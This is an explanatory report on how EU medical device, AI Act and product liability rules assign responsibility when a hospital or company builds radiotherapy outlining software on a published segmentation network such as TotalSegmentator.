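# Who is responsible when a hospital or software company builds a medical device on someone else's pre-trained model

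## The roles and rules a reader needs first

Hospitals and software companies increasingly build medical software around pre-trained models, which someone else has trained and supplies as a file of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Someone has to answer for that software if it harms a patient or an inspector asks for evidence that it works, and the organisation that trained the model is often not the one that brought it into the clinic.

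A hospital engineer might download a segmentation network, a model that labels each point of a CT scan with the organ or lesion it belongs to, so that the radiotherapy department can use its outlines to plan treatment. Staff plan how to aim radiation at a tumour while keeping the dose to nearby organs under fixed limits. Someone has to outline those organs before planning can start. A specialist may need an hour or more for a complicated case, and the network needs minutes. But if the network draws the spinal cord a centimetre to one side, the plan will protect the wrong tissue.

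The group that trained the network and put it online is the model publisher. The hospital is the integrator, the party that builds the model into software for use on patients. (A software company can equally well be the integrator, and several of the cases below concern companies.)

### What the download contains

The engineer gets the weights and code to run them. The code also prepares each scan, for instance by resampling it to a fixed spacing between points, and a network can fail badly on scans prepared differently. The model comes with a licence, which may forbid commercial or clinical use, and may also come with a model card, a short description of the training data, test results and known limits. There is often a research paper too, which reports accuracy as a Dice coefficient, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the model's outline and a reference outline.

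The training scans are usually missing because they are patient data, though some groups do publish them. The design records are usually missing too. They would show why the developers chose these scans, who drew the reference outlines, which faults turned up and what anyone did about them. There is hardly ever a risk analysis, which lists the ways the software could hurt a patient and a measure against each. A research group could not easily write one, because the risk depends on what people do with the outlines. A five-millimetre error is harmless in a study of average liver volume, but it may harm a patient if the outline is used to aim a radiation beam.

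The hospital can fix some of this itself by writing a risk analysis and testing the network on its own scans. But it cannot find out which patients' data the publisher trained on if the publisher never recorded that or will not share it.

### How software becomes a medical device

The engineer's project currently falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation or MDR. Under the MDR, software is a medical device when its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. General-purpose software is not a device, even when a hospital uses it. Whether the software runs on a cloud server or a local workstation makes no difference.

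Whether software is a medical device therefore depends on its intended purpose, which the MDR ties to what the manufacturer has stated on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales material, and in the clinical evaluation. The definition does not depend on how the network works or how accurate it is, so the same weights can be a research tool in one setting and part of a medical device in another.

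A network published for research is normally not a device because its publisher has given it no medical purpose. Offering it for free does not exempt the publisher, since the MDR covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A "research use only" line in the licence does not necessarily rule out a medical purpose either. If the project's web page also advertises organ outlines for radiotherapy clinics, that page is a promotional statement, and an authority could reasonably infer a medical purpose from it.

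In the example, the publisher has not claimed a medical purpose for the model. The hospital gives it one when the radiotherapy department decides that planners should use the outlines to set dose limits for patients. From then on there is a medical device, and it needs a manufacturer. Having a planner check and correct every outline lowers the risk, but the purpose is still medical.

### Manufacturer, provider, deployer and notified body

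Under the MDR, a manufacturer is whoever makes a device, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer. It has to show that the device meets the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, partly through a clinical evaluation, which is a planned review of clinical data on the device. It has to run a risk management system and a quality management system (written procedures for designing, checking and monitoring its products). It also has to keep technical documentation, the file of design, risk, test and clinical evidence. After release, it has to collect information about the device in use and report serious incidents. It also needs enough financial cover to pay for the damage a defective device might do.

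For most devices above the lowest risk class, the manufacturer also needs a notified body, an independent organisation designated under the MDR. The notified body examines the device or the manufacturer's procedures before the device may carry the CE mark, which indicates that it conforms to EU rules. The whole process of showing that a device meets the legal requirements is called the conformity assessment.

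The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from a different law, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which covers artificial intelligence in every sector. Their current definitions are in *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or commissions one from someone else, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes.

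The two laws use different names for roughly the same party. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group of member-state representatives (MDCG, 2025) and its counterpart under the AI Act, the Artificial Intelligence Board, issued joint guidance on how the names relate. MDCG 2025-6 treats the MDR's "manufacturer" as the AI Act's "provider". It distinguishes the MDR's "user", the individual who works with the device (here the planner at the screen), from the AI Act's "deployer", which is normally the hospital. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the laws mean, but national regulators use it. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, gives manufacturers the same reading.

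If a company builds the outlining software and sells it, the roles fall out neatly. The company is manufacturer and provider, and the hospital is deployer. In the engineer's project there is no company, and the hospital ends up with all three roles:

- It is the manufacturer, because its engineer turned the network into working software and the hospital decided what the software is for.
- It is the provider, because it puts an AI system into service under its own name.
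- It is the deployer, because its own staff use the system on its patients.

The MDR's "manufacturer" matches the AI Act's "provider" closely for a company, but a little less exactly for a hospital. The MDR's definition of a manufacturer includes marketing the device, and a hospital that uses its own software markets nothing. Article 5 of the MDR closes most of this gap. Under it, a device that a health institution makes and uses itself counts as put into service, and the "manufacturing health institution" must publish a declaration about the device. The AI Act doesn't have this problem because its definition of "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

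The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. The hospital downloaded the model, but it built the part that fetches a scan from its archive and hands an outline to the planning software, which the weights alone cannot do. The Act uses the term "downstream provider" for a provider that integrates a model into an AI system, whether the model is its own or another party's. The engineer could argue more strongly that the hospital developed nothing if the publisher supplied a finished application and the hospital only installed it, though even then the hospital would have given it its medical purpose.

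The publisher holds none of these roles for the hospital's software. It may have separate obligations as a component supplier, depending partly on whether it charges for the model.

### When a device counts as high-risk AI

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. According to Fimea's summary, a provider's duties for these systems include risk and quality management, control over the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and registration. A deployer has fewer duties, chiefly to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it and report irregularities.

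The test for AI in regulated products is in Article 6(1), and the wording in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets two conditions. Applied to medical devices, they are:

1. The AI system is itself a medical device, or it is intended as a safety component of one.
2. The device has to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party, which under the MDR means a notified body.

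Both conditions must hold. Stand-alone outlining software meets condition 1 because it is itself the device. If a company builds the same network into a larger treatment-planning product, the network is only a component, and it is harder to decide whether it is a safety component. Its purpose is to save the planner time, and the AI Act does not count convenience or efficiency as a safety function. But a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

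The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI system that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is energy efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Similarly, the outlining feature exists for speed, but a misplaced outline could send radiation into a healthy organ. A network that only sorted the department's worklist by appointment time would probably not be a safety component.

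A device's risk class determines whether a notified body has to assess it. The MDR has four main classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk, and Rule 11 of its Annex VIII assigns software to them. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa, and the class rises with the harm that such a decision could cause. The table shows Rule 11 as the EU adopted it in 2017, next to the MDCG's interpretation of the consequences under the AI Act.

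| MDR status | Software that belongs there | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | Software that fits none of the descriptions below | No, with a few exceptions such as devices with a measuring function | No, with the same exceptions |
| Class IIa | Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, or monitors physiological processes | Yes | Yes |
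| Class IIb | The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, or where changes in vital signs could mean immediate danger | Yes | Yes |
| Class III | The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Yes | Yes |
| In-house device | Software that one health institution makes and uses itself under Article 5(5) | No | No |

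Outlines for radiotherapy inform decisions about treatment, so commercial software that draws them is at least class IIa. One could argue for IIb or higher, because a misplaced beam can harm the patient. A higher class would mean closer scrutiny by the notified body, but the software is high-risk under the AI Act either way, because every class from IIa upwards needs a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the "vast majority" of AI-enabled devices need one and are therefore high-risk.

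A device's class under the MDR determines whether its AI is high-risk under the AI Act, but a high-risk label does not raise the device's MDR class.

Under the last row of the table, the engineer's hospital needs no notified body if it meets the conditions for an in-house device. On the MDCG's reading, the system is then not high-risk, although the same software sold by a company would be. The hospital would still be a provider and a deployer, but it would not have the high-risk duties that usually make those roles important. The conditions are demanding, and the Leipzig case below goes through them.

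### What applies now and what applies from 2028

The MDR has applied since May 2021, so the engineer's project must comply with it now, without waiting for the AI Act. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its definitions have applied since February 2025, along with the bans on certain practices and a duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI.

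The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late. The amendment did not change the two conditions of Article 6(1), but it added paragraphs on safety components. These exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The MDCG's guidance is a year older than the amendment, but its reading of the two conditions still fits the text.

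Systems already in use get further relief. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before 2 August 2028, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A probably unintended effect is that companies have some reason to keep an old network when a better one comes out. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The amendment does not define "public authorities", and a publicly owned hospital that buys such a system would be unwise to assume that it is not one.

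What the duties require may still change before 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where AI Act requirements can be limited because a product law such as the MDR already gives equal protection. This is a concession to manufacturers who object to meeting both laws at once. Guidelines on combining the paperwork are due by 1 August 2027. For now, manufacturers have to plan for both sets of requirements, which a single conformity assessment will cover. Notified bodies under the MDR may carry out that assessment if they have shown the necessary competence in AI, and they have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act as well.

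## The European rules on suppliers of free and paid components

A publisher's obligations as a supplier depend largely on whether it sells its model or gives it away. Article 25 of the AI Act covers what a supplier must share with the company that builds its component into a high-risk system, while the new Product Liability Directive covers compensation when the finished product injures someone.

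Suppose a company sells outlining software to radiotherapy departments. The software is high-risk AI because a notified body must assess it. The company could license its segmentation network from a vendor, or it could download an equally accurate one that a university group has published under an open-source licence.

### When the product manufacturer becomes the provider

Article 25(3) concerns high-risk AI that serves as a safety component of a product under one of several EU product laws, the MDR among them. The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a page of the European Commission's help site for the Act. The product manufacturer becomes the provider of the AI in either of two situations:

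- The AI goes on the market together with the product, under the manufacturer's name or trademark.
- The AI goes into service under the manufacturer's name when the product is already on the market, for instance because the maker of a treatment-planning program adds automatic outlining in an update.

The maker of the planning program therefore cannot pass the provider's duties back to the vendor that trained the network, even if the vendor wrote all of the AI code. The provider is the company whose name is on the product, so if the vendor sold the network directly to hospitals as a plug-in under its own brand, the vendor would be the provider of the plug-in.

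Paragraph 3 does not quite fit the company in the example, because its outlining software is not a component of another product. The company still counts as a provider because it meets the Act's general definition of one.

### What a supplier has to agree to

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the third party that supplies part of it must make a written agreement. The part can be an AI model, a tool, a service or almost anything else used in the system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art".

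For the outlining software, information might mean an account of how the vendor chose its training scans. Technical access might mean a test version that also reports how confident the network is at each point, and assistance might mean an engineer who can answer the notified body's questions. The reference to the state of the art limits all three, so the vendor would not have to explain why the network drew a particular boundary if nobody in the field knows how to do that. The Act leaves the details and the price to the parties and has no default terms if they cannot agree.

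The duty does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components publicly accessible under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, even when they are free.

A segmentation network under an open-source licence is very probably still exempt after the July 2026 amendment, although the new wording leaves some doubt. The old and new wording, printed together in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, differ only in that legislators added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might supply, but not to the list of things that are exempt. On a strict reading, a freely published model might therefore no longer be exempt. But the exemption expressly leaves out general-purpose models, which would be pointless if models did not count as components.

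A component does not qualify for the exemption just because it is free to download. Many research networks have licences that forbid commercial use, so they are not open-source in the usual sense and the exemption does not cover them. The company would need the publisher's permission to lawfully sell a product containing such a network, and that would be a good time to ask for the training records too. Under Recital 103 of the Act, the exemption also does not apply to publishers who make money from a component in other ways, such as by selling technical support for it.

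Article 25(4) is one of the high-risk duties, so it applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, the company gets from its vendor only what their contract provides. On the MDCG's reading, an in-house device is not high-risk, so a hospital that builds one cannot insist on an Article 25(4) agreement, even with a vendor it pays.

### One product with two possible suppliers

The Act does not list what a provider may ask for. Schnurr (2026) tried to work it out by going through the provider's duties one by one in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a study for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. The table applies the study's proposals to the outlining software.

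| The company's duty in both versions | What it can ask the vendor for | What it has if it downloads the network |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The network's intended purpose, the risks the vendor found, its measures against them and the scope of its tests | Whatever the paper and model card mention |
| Data governance (Article 10) | The content, quality checks, bias checks and known gaps of the training, validation and test scans | The published description of the data, and occasionally the scans themselves |
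| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Logs, if the network runs on the vendor's servers | Its own logs, since it runs the network itself |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Average performance, how and why it varies, test procedures and known vulnerabilities | Published Dice coefficients and its own test results |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Notice of changes and new faults, and patches | Public bug reports and new releases, if there are any |
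| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Prompt answers, and news of incidents in other products that use the network | No right to an answer |

The left-hand column is the same for both versions because none of these duties depends on how the company obtained the network. A notified body would ask the company the same questions about training data whether the network came from the university or the vendor. The exemption removes the publisher's duty to help the company but none of the company's own duties.

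The vendor doesn't have to grant every request either. Schnurr argues that a request must be necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and that the provider can justify asking for more when a component has more influence on the system's risks. The network in the outlining software produces nearly the whole result, so the company could justify asking for a lot. It would have a much weaker case for questioning the maker of the library that opens image files.

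Trade secrets also limit what a supplier must share. Article 25(5) protects them, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. For a supplier under paragraph 4, Schnurr relies on Recital 88, under which the duty to share should not compromise intellectual property or trade secrets. The supplier could probably keep its source code and weights secret. For less sensitive material, such as test procedures, Schnurr recommends a confidentiality agreement. Highly sensitive material could go to a regulator or a trusted private body, which would check it on the company's behalf. Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for either route.

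### What the CERRE study found about longer chains

The vendor may have suppliers of its own, such as a data company that sold it annotated scans or another firm whose network it started from. Article 25(4) mentions only the provider and whoever supplies it, which suggests that the company building the device should make a separate agreement with everyone involved. Schnurr considers this unworkable because the company may not know who these suppliers are, and they may not know that the company exists.

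The study instead recommends that the data company inform the vendor and the vendor inform the company, each under its existing contract. Article 25(4) barely covers the agreement between the data company and the vendor, so the outcome depends on what those two have negotiated. The approach also fails if the vendor's network is a fine-tuned version of a free one, because the company has then paid for a right to information that the vendor never had.

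Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. A supplier could rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless its behaviour showed that it knew of such a use and accepted it, so a vendor that advertised its network to hospitals could not rely on a term forbidding medical use. This is a proposal for applying the law, and Article 25(4) itself contains no such opt-out.

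The study is a legal and economic analysis and includes no survey of how companies and suppliers deal with each other in practice. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the views in the study. A narrower duty would suit large technology suppliers. Schnurr does acknowledge that contracts will not solve everything, because a powerful supplier may refuse reasonable terms and voluntary cooperation may fail just after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most.

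Standard contract terms would help a small company facing a large vendor. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, to recommend such terms for voluntary use, and it would have to publish them free of charge. In June 2026, Schnurr still treated them as a future task. The Commission also planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to a copy of its list in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

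Different model clauses already exist for public bodies that buy AI systems. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding templates, with one version for high-risk systems and another for the rest. A public hospital could use the high-risk version when it buys finished outlining software, but the clauses were not written for a software company's contract with its network vendor. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) includes a disclaimer that the clauses do not represent the Commission's official position.

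### The dispute over the open-source exemption

The main objection to the exemption is that it leaves integrators with duties they cannot fulfil. The company must account for the training data, but if it downloaded the network, only the university group knows what the data were. Schnurr reports that several observers doubt whether providers in complex chains can comply on their own. The study's minimum is that a supplier should hand over whatever the provider needs and cannot reasonably obtain itself, but a publisher covered by the exemption does not have to do this.

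The argument against placing duties on unpaid publishers is that it would end open release. The university group earns nothing from the company's sales. If every company that downloaded the file could demand a written agreement, the group would have to negotiate with companies all over Europe, and it would be easier to take the network down. Schnurr similarly predicts that suppliers in general may withhold components from high-risk uses if the duties look uncertain or excessive, and that patients could lose useful treatments as a result. The study offers no data for this, but it seems more likely for unpaid publishers, who lose no revenue by withdrawing, than for vendors.

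The objection is convincing for data governance but weak for the other duties, which the company can largely fulfil through its own analysis, testing and monitoring. If the group kept no usable records of its training data, the company may have to use a different network, pay someone to document a new training run, or train its own. These options are expensive, but the company is the one that expects to profit from the product, and it would be odd to let it sell a high-risk device with unexplained training data because the network was free.

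Schnurr suggests that suppliers publish general, non-sensitive information once, so they don't have to answer the same questions repeatedly. A university group could do this by stating in a model card where the scans came from, who drew the reference outlines and where the network fails. Recital 89 of the AI Act encourages open-source developers to publish such documentation but does not require it. Making a short model card mandatory could be a compromise. It would burden suppliers much less than a written agreement with every user, though it would not help if the group had never recorded the facts.

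Like the AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act treats free and paid components differently. It is a security law for digital products and does not apply to medical devices under the MDR. OSADL (2026), an industry association for open-source software, explains that proprietary components come with a "chain of responsibility" that open-source components lack. With either kind of component, the manufacturer has to ensure that its product as a whole is secure.

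### Who compensates an injured patient

Patients can seek damages under the product liability rules in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), but not under the AI Act. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires.

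The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after 9 December, and the 1985 directive was to continue only for products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

Suppose the outlining software draws a patient's spinal cord a centimetre to one side, the planner misses the error and radiation damages the cord. Under Article 8, the company is liable as the device's manufacturer, even if the defect is in a component it chose to build in. If it licensed the network, the vendor is also liable, provided that a defect in the network made the device defective. The patient can claim the full amount from either. Under Article 13, the planner's mistake does not reduce what they owe the patient, because the planner is a third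 party.

The company and the vendor can then dispute their shares of the liability under national law. The vendor is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the company's design or instructions, for example because the company asked for a network for adults and then marketed the software for children. A small vendor can also have the company waive its right to recover compensation from the vendor, and start-ups will presumably ask for this. Neither the company nor the vendor can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

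If the company downloaded the network from the university group, the patient can normally claim only from the company. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software, but the software's developer cannot. The company therefore has no co-defendant and cannot recover the money from anyone under the directive, so its insurer may well want to know where the network came from.

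Putting software on an open repository is not commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit organisation normally isn't either. Charging a price is commercial, and so is asking for users' personal data, unless the publisher uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A firm that gives a network away to attract customers to its paid cloud service is a harder case. The release is part of its business, so a court could reasonably find that the exclusion does not apply.

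The directive does not mention model weights. Under Recital 13, information and "the mere source code of software" are not products, so a vendor might argue that weights are only information because they are a file of numbers. I don't expect that argument to work for a network supplied with the code to run it, since AI systems count as software and a component can be intangible.

### Disclosure and presumptions of defect

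The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, which would be very hard without the company's files. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. For the outlining software, the treatment plan and the scan might be enough. The company would then have to produce relevant material such as its risk analysis, test results and complaint records. The court can protect trade secrets and order the company to present the material in an understandable form.

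Article 10 contains several presumptions that help the patient further. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

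A company that downloaded its network has fewer records to disclose. The directive does not penalise it for that alone, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. But the AI Act's data governance rules will be mandatory for the outlining software from August 2028, and without those records the company may be unable to show that it met them. The patient may then argue that the software breached a safety requirement and that the court should presume a defect. Courts will have to decide whether the missing records relate closely enough to a misplaced outline to justify that presumption.

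The company may also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault at the time. This defence depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so it would be hard to use if a public bug report had described the fault, even if the company hadn't read it. The company remains responsible for safety updates as long as it can supply them. A more accurate version of the university's network does not by itself make the old one defective, but ignoring a fix for a dangerous fault might.

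The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market or into service, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Radiation damage can take years to appear, so the longer period could matter here.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reviewed all 27 countries in late summer. The table updates its findings for Germany, where parliament adopted a law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

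| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by late summer 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps but no published draft by late summer | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

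Some countries in the lower rows have made progress since then, but several will miss the deadline. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

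If a country misses the deadline, a patient who sues a private company there will generally have to rely on the old national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. A patient who sues a public hospital can sometimes rely on the directive itself, because the hospital is a public body.

National laws will also differ a little. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the fault. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for patients to use the presumptions. The directive does not expressly allow countries to change that threshold, so the courts may have to decide whether they can.

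### Whether a hospital's own device is covered

The directive very probably covers an in-house device, even though the hospital never sells it. Under Article 4, anyone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer. The directive also covers products that go into service without first going on the market, as long as their first use is part of a commercial activity.

Treating patients probably counts as a commercial activity even when the hospital is public. Recital 26 includes "products manufactured for the provision of a service financed by public funds" and names medical devices among the products that may go into service without a sale. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but the EU's Court of Justice took the same view of the 1985 directive in its 2001 *Veedfald* judgment. A publicly owned hospital's pharmacy had made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and a defect in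 the fluid ruined a kidney before transplantation. The Court held that the hospital's owner could not avoid liability on the ground that public funds paid for the treatment.

The two laws therefore treat the hospital engineer's project from the start of this report quite differently. On the MDCG's reading, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to an in-house device. But if the device injures a patient, the hospital can be liable as its manufacturer even if it was not careless, in addition to any claim for negligent treatment. If the network came from a non-commercial publisher under an open-source licence, the hospital bears that manufacturer's liability alone. A device that the hospital first used before 9 December 2026 stays under the old liability rules, which did not say clearly whether software was a product.

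## A company seeking a CE mark for software built on a published network

The work a company must do to build on a free network depends on what the publisher has released. TotalSegmentator, which labels organs, bones, muscles and blood vessels on CT scans, is easier to build on than most because its developers at University Hospital Basel have published much of their training data along with the weights.

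Suppose the company from the last section builds its outlining software on TotalSegmentator. The software outlines the spinal cord, lungs, oesophagus and a few other organs, and a planner corrects the outlines. The company wants to sell the software across the European Union, so the software needs a CE mark.

### What the Basel group has published

Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022) describe the first version in *TotalSegmentator*. They drew 1,204 CT examinations at random from routine clinical scans made in 2012, 2016 and 2020, so the patients' ages, diseases and scanners vary. They labelled 104 structures, trained the network on 1,082 of the scans, used 57 for validation and kept 65 for the final test. The average Dice coefficient on those 65 was 0.943.

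The company builds on version 2.18.0 of the software, which is newer than the version in the paper. According to University Hospital Basel's *TotalSegmentator*, the project's page on GitHub, the paper refers to version 1, and the main network now labels 117 structures on CT. The public dataset has 1,228 CT scans, which are "a large part" of the training data but not all of it. NIH's *TotalSegmentator on Biowulf*, a user guide for a US government computing cluster, shows version 2.18.0 in use in August 2026. Flywheel's *Release Notes* (2026) show that the imaging software firm packaged the same version in October.

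The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and the Basel group offers the weights for the 117 main structures "for any usage". Weights for some specialised tasks, such as outlining the chambers of the heart, are free only for non-commercial users, and a company has to ask for a commercial licence. From August 2028, the group would very probably have no obligations to the company for the main network. For the heart-chamber network, it would need a written agreement with the company under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, because the open-source exemption would not cover that network. An EU authority might struggle to enforce this requirement against a Swiss hospital.

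The GitHub page states that the tool is "not a medical device and is not intended for clinical usage". The group's model card for the 104-structure version, *TotalSegmentator* (Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues, 2025), is less consistent. It gives radiotherapy planning "in any clinical setting" as an indication for use and lists radiation oncologists among the intended users, but it also calls the network a research tool and makes no regulatory claims. An authority that wanted to treat the hospital as a manufacturer could quote the indication and the list of users, although the disclaimers would probably outweigh them. The ambiguity doesn't help the company, because its own software has a medical purpose either way.

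### What goes into the file

Three international standards shape most of the company's file. ISO 13485 covers the quality management system, including the control of suppliers. IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning to maintenance, and ISO 14971 covers risk management. The MDR makes none of them compulsory, but it requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art. A company that ignored these standards would have to show that its own methods were as good. BSI, a notified body, cites the state-of-the-art requirement as the basis for having AI specialists review the AI parts of a device's documentation.

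IEC 62304 classifies software like TotalSegmentator as SOUP, or software of unknown provenance. This category covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. The table lists what the company can take from the Basel group for each part of the file and what it has to add.

| Required item | What the paper and repository supply | What is missing | How the company can fill the gap |
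|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and class | Possible uses and a disclaimer of clinical use | A defined medical purpose, patient group and user | Write its own statement and classify the software under Rule 11 |
| Supplier control (ISO 13485) | Open code, a contact address and a release history | A quality agreement and any promise to announce changes | Assess the project as a supplier and test every version it receives |
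| SOUP (IEC 62304) | Version numbers, hardware needs and public bug reports | Requirements for this use, and full development records | Freeze one version, write requirements for it and review its faults |
| Risk analysis (ISO 14971) | A short list of typical failures | Their effect on patients, their frequency and safeguards | Trace each failure through to the treatment plan |
| Clinical evaluation (MDR) | Dice coefficients, and studies by other groups | Evidence that planners produce safe plans with the software | Test the finished product with planners and real plans |
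| Cybersecurity | Source code and a list of required libraries | A threat analysis and guaranteed patches | Check the libraries, store the weights locally and block outside connections |
| Monitoring after sale | Public bug reports and new releases | Any information from the company's customers | Collect complaints and measure how much planners correct |
| Training data (AI Act, Article 10) | Most of the scans and outlines, and a description of how the group made them | The remaining scans, and checks for this intended purpose | Audit the public scans, question the group or retrain the network |

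### Intended purpose and class

The company should write a narrow intended purpose, because it needs evidence for everything that purpose covers. The purpose could be limited to outlining twelve named organs on planning scans of adults, for trained staff to correct before use. The company would then not have to show that TotalSegmentator can outline a gallbladder or process an MR scan.

A company can also use the intended purpose to stay outside the MDR. The page for OsiriX's *TotalSegmentator*, a plug-in for a medical image viewer, advertises a better workflow for radiologists but tells customers not to use the plug-in for patient care. The advertising makes it doubtful that an authority would accept this disclaimer. Such a disclaimer would not work for a product that only radiotherapy departments have reason to buy.

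Rule 11 puts the software in at least class IIa, and on a strict reading in class III, because spinal cord damage can be permanent. The company can argue against class III on the grounds that the planner corrects every outline and others check the plan before treatment, but it has to put this reasoning in writing and the notified body has to accept it. The class may also change, because the Commission's pending reform of the MDR would rewrite Rule 11, as the German medical technology association BVMed (2026) told manufacturers in June.

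### The network as a supplied component

ISO 13485 tells a manufacturer to choose suppliers by set criteria, specify what it is buying and verify what arrives, with more effort where the risk is greater. A firm that buys steel for needles can visit the steelworks and sign a quality agreement. The outlining company can do neither with a GitHub page. It can still record who maintains the project, how quickly they fix faults, whether the work has passed peer review and what would happen if the group stopped. Beyond that it has to rely on its own tests. (If it also licensed the heart-chamber weights, it could ask for notice of changes in the contract.)

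IEC 62304 requires the company to identify the software of unknown provenance (SOUP), state what that software must do, review its known faults and plan for updates. The company does not have to reconstruct design records that it never had.

To identify the copy of TotalSegmentator it used, the company needs to record more than the version number, such as 2.18.0. The program normally downloads its weights separately, and it relies on nnU-Net, a general framework for training segmentation networks, which in turn relies on other libraries. The company needs the version of each, and every set of weights needs a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The company also has to fix the settings. A fast mode works on points 3 mm apart instead of 1.5 mm, and an option that limits the output to chosen organs can be less accurate for small ones. In one release, the developers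 made the main network faster by reducing the overlap between the patches of the scan it processes. This lowered the Dice coefficient by only 0.001, but it changed the outlines even with the same weights.

The company then writes requirements for the network as if it had commissioned the software. For example, the cord outline must have no gaps, must stay within 2 mm of a specialist's outline at nearly every point, and must be ready within five minutes on a given computer. The requirements must also cover how the network connects to the rest of the product. Flywheel had to fix a crash caused by a missing output folder and correct a file name ending that did not match what version 2.18.0 produced. If a fault like these keeps a planning program from finding the new outline, the program might load an old one.

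The standard requires the manufacturer to review the publisher's list of known faults and decide whether any could put a patient at risk. This matters because one release of TotalSegmentator corrected rib labels that were in the wrong order, and others fixed critical faults in the fast mode. The company has to check whether each public bug report affects version 2.18.0, the chosen settings and the twelve organs. An empty list would be weak evidence that the software has no faults, since users of a free tool have no duty to report them.

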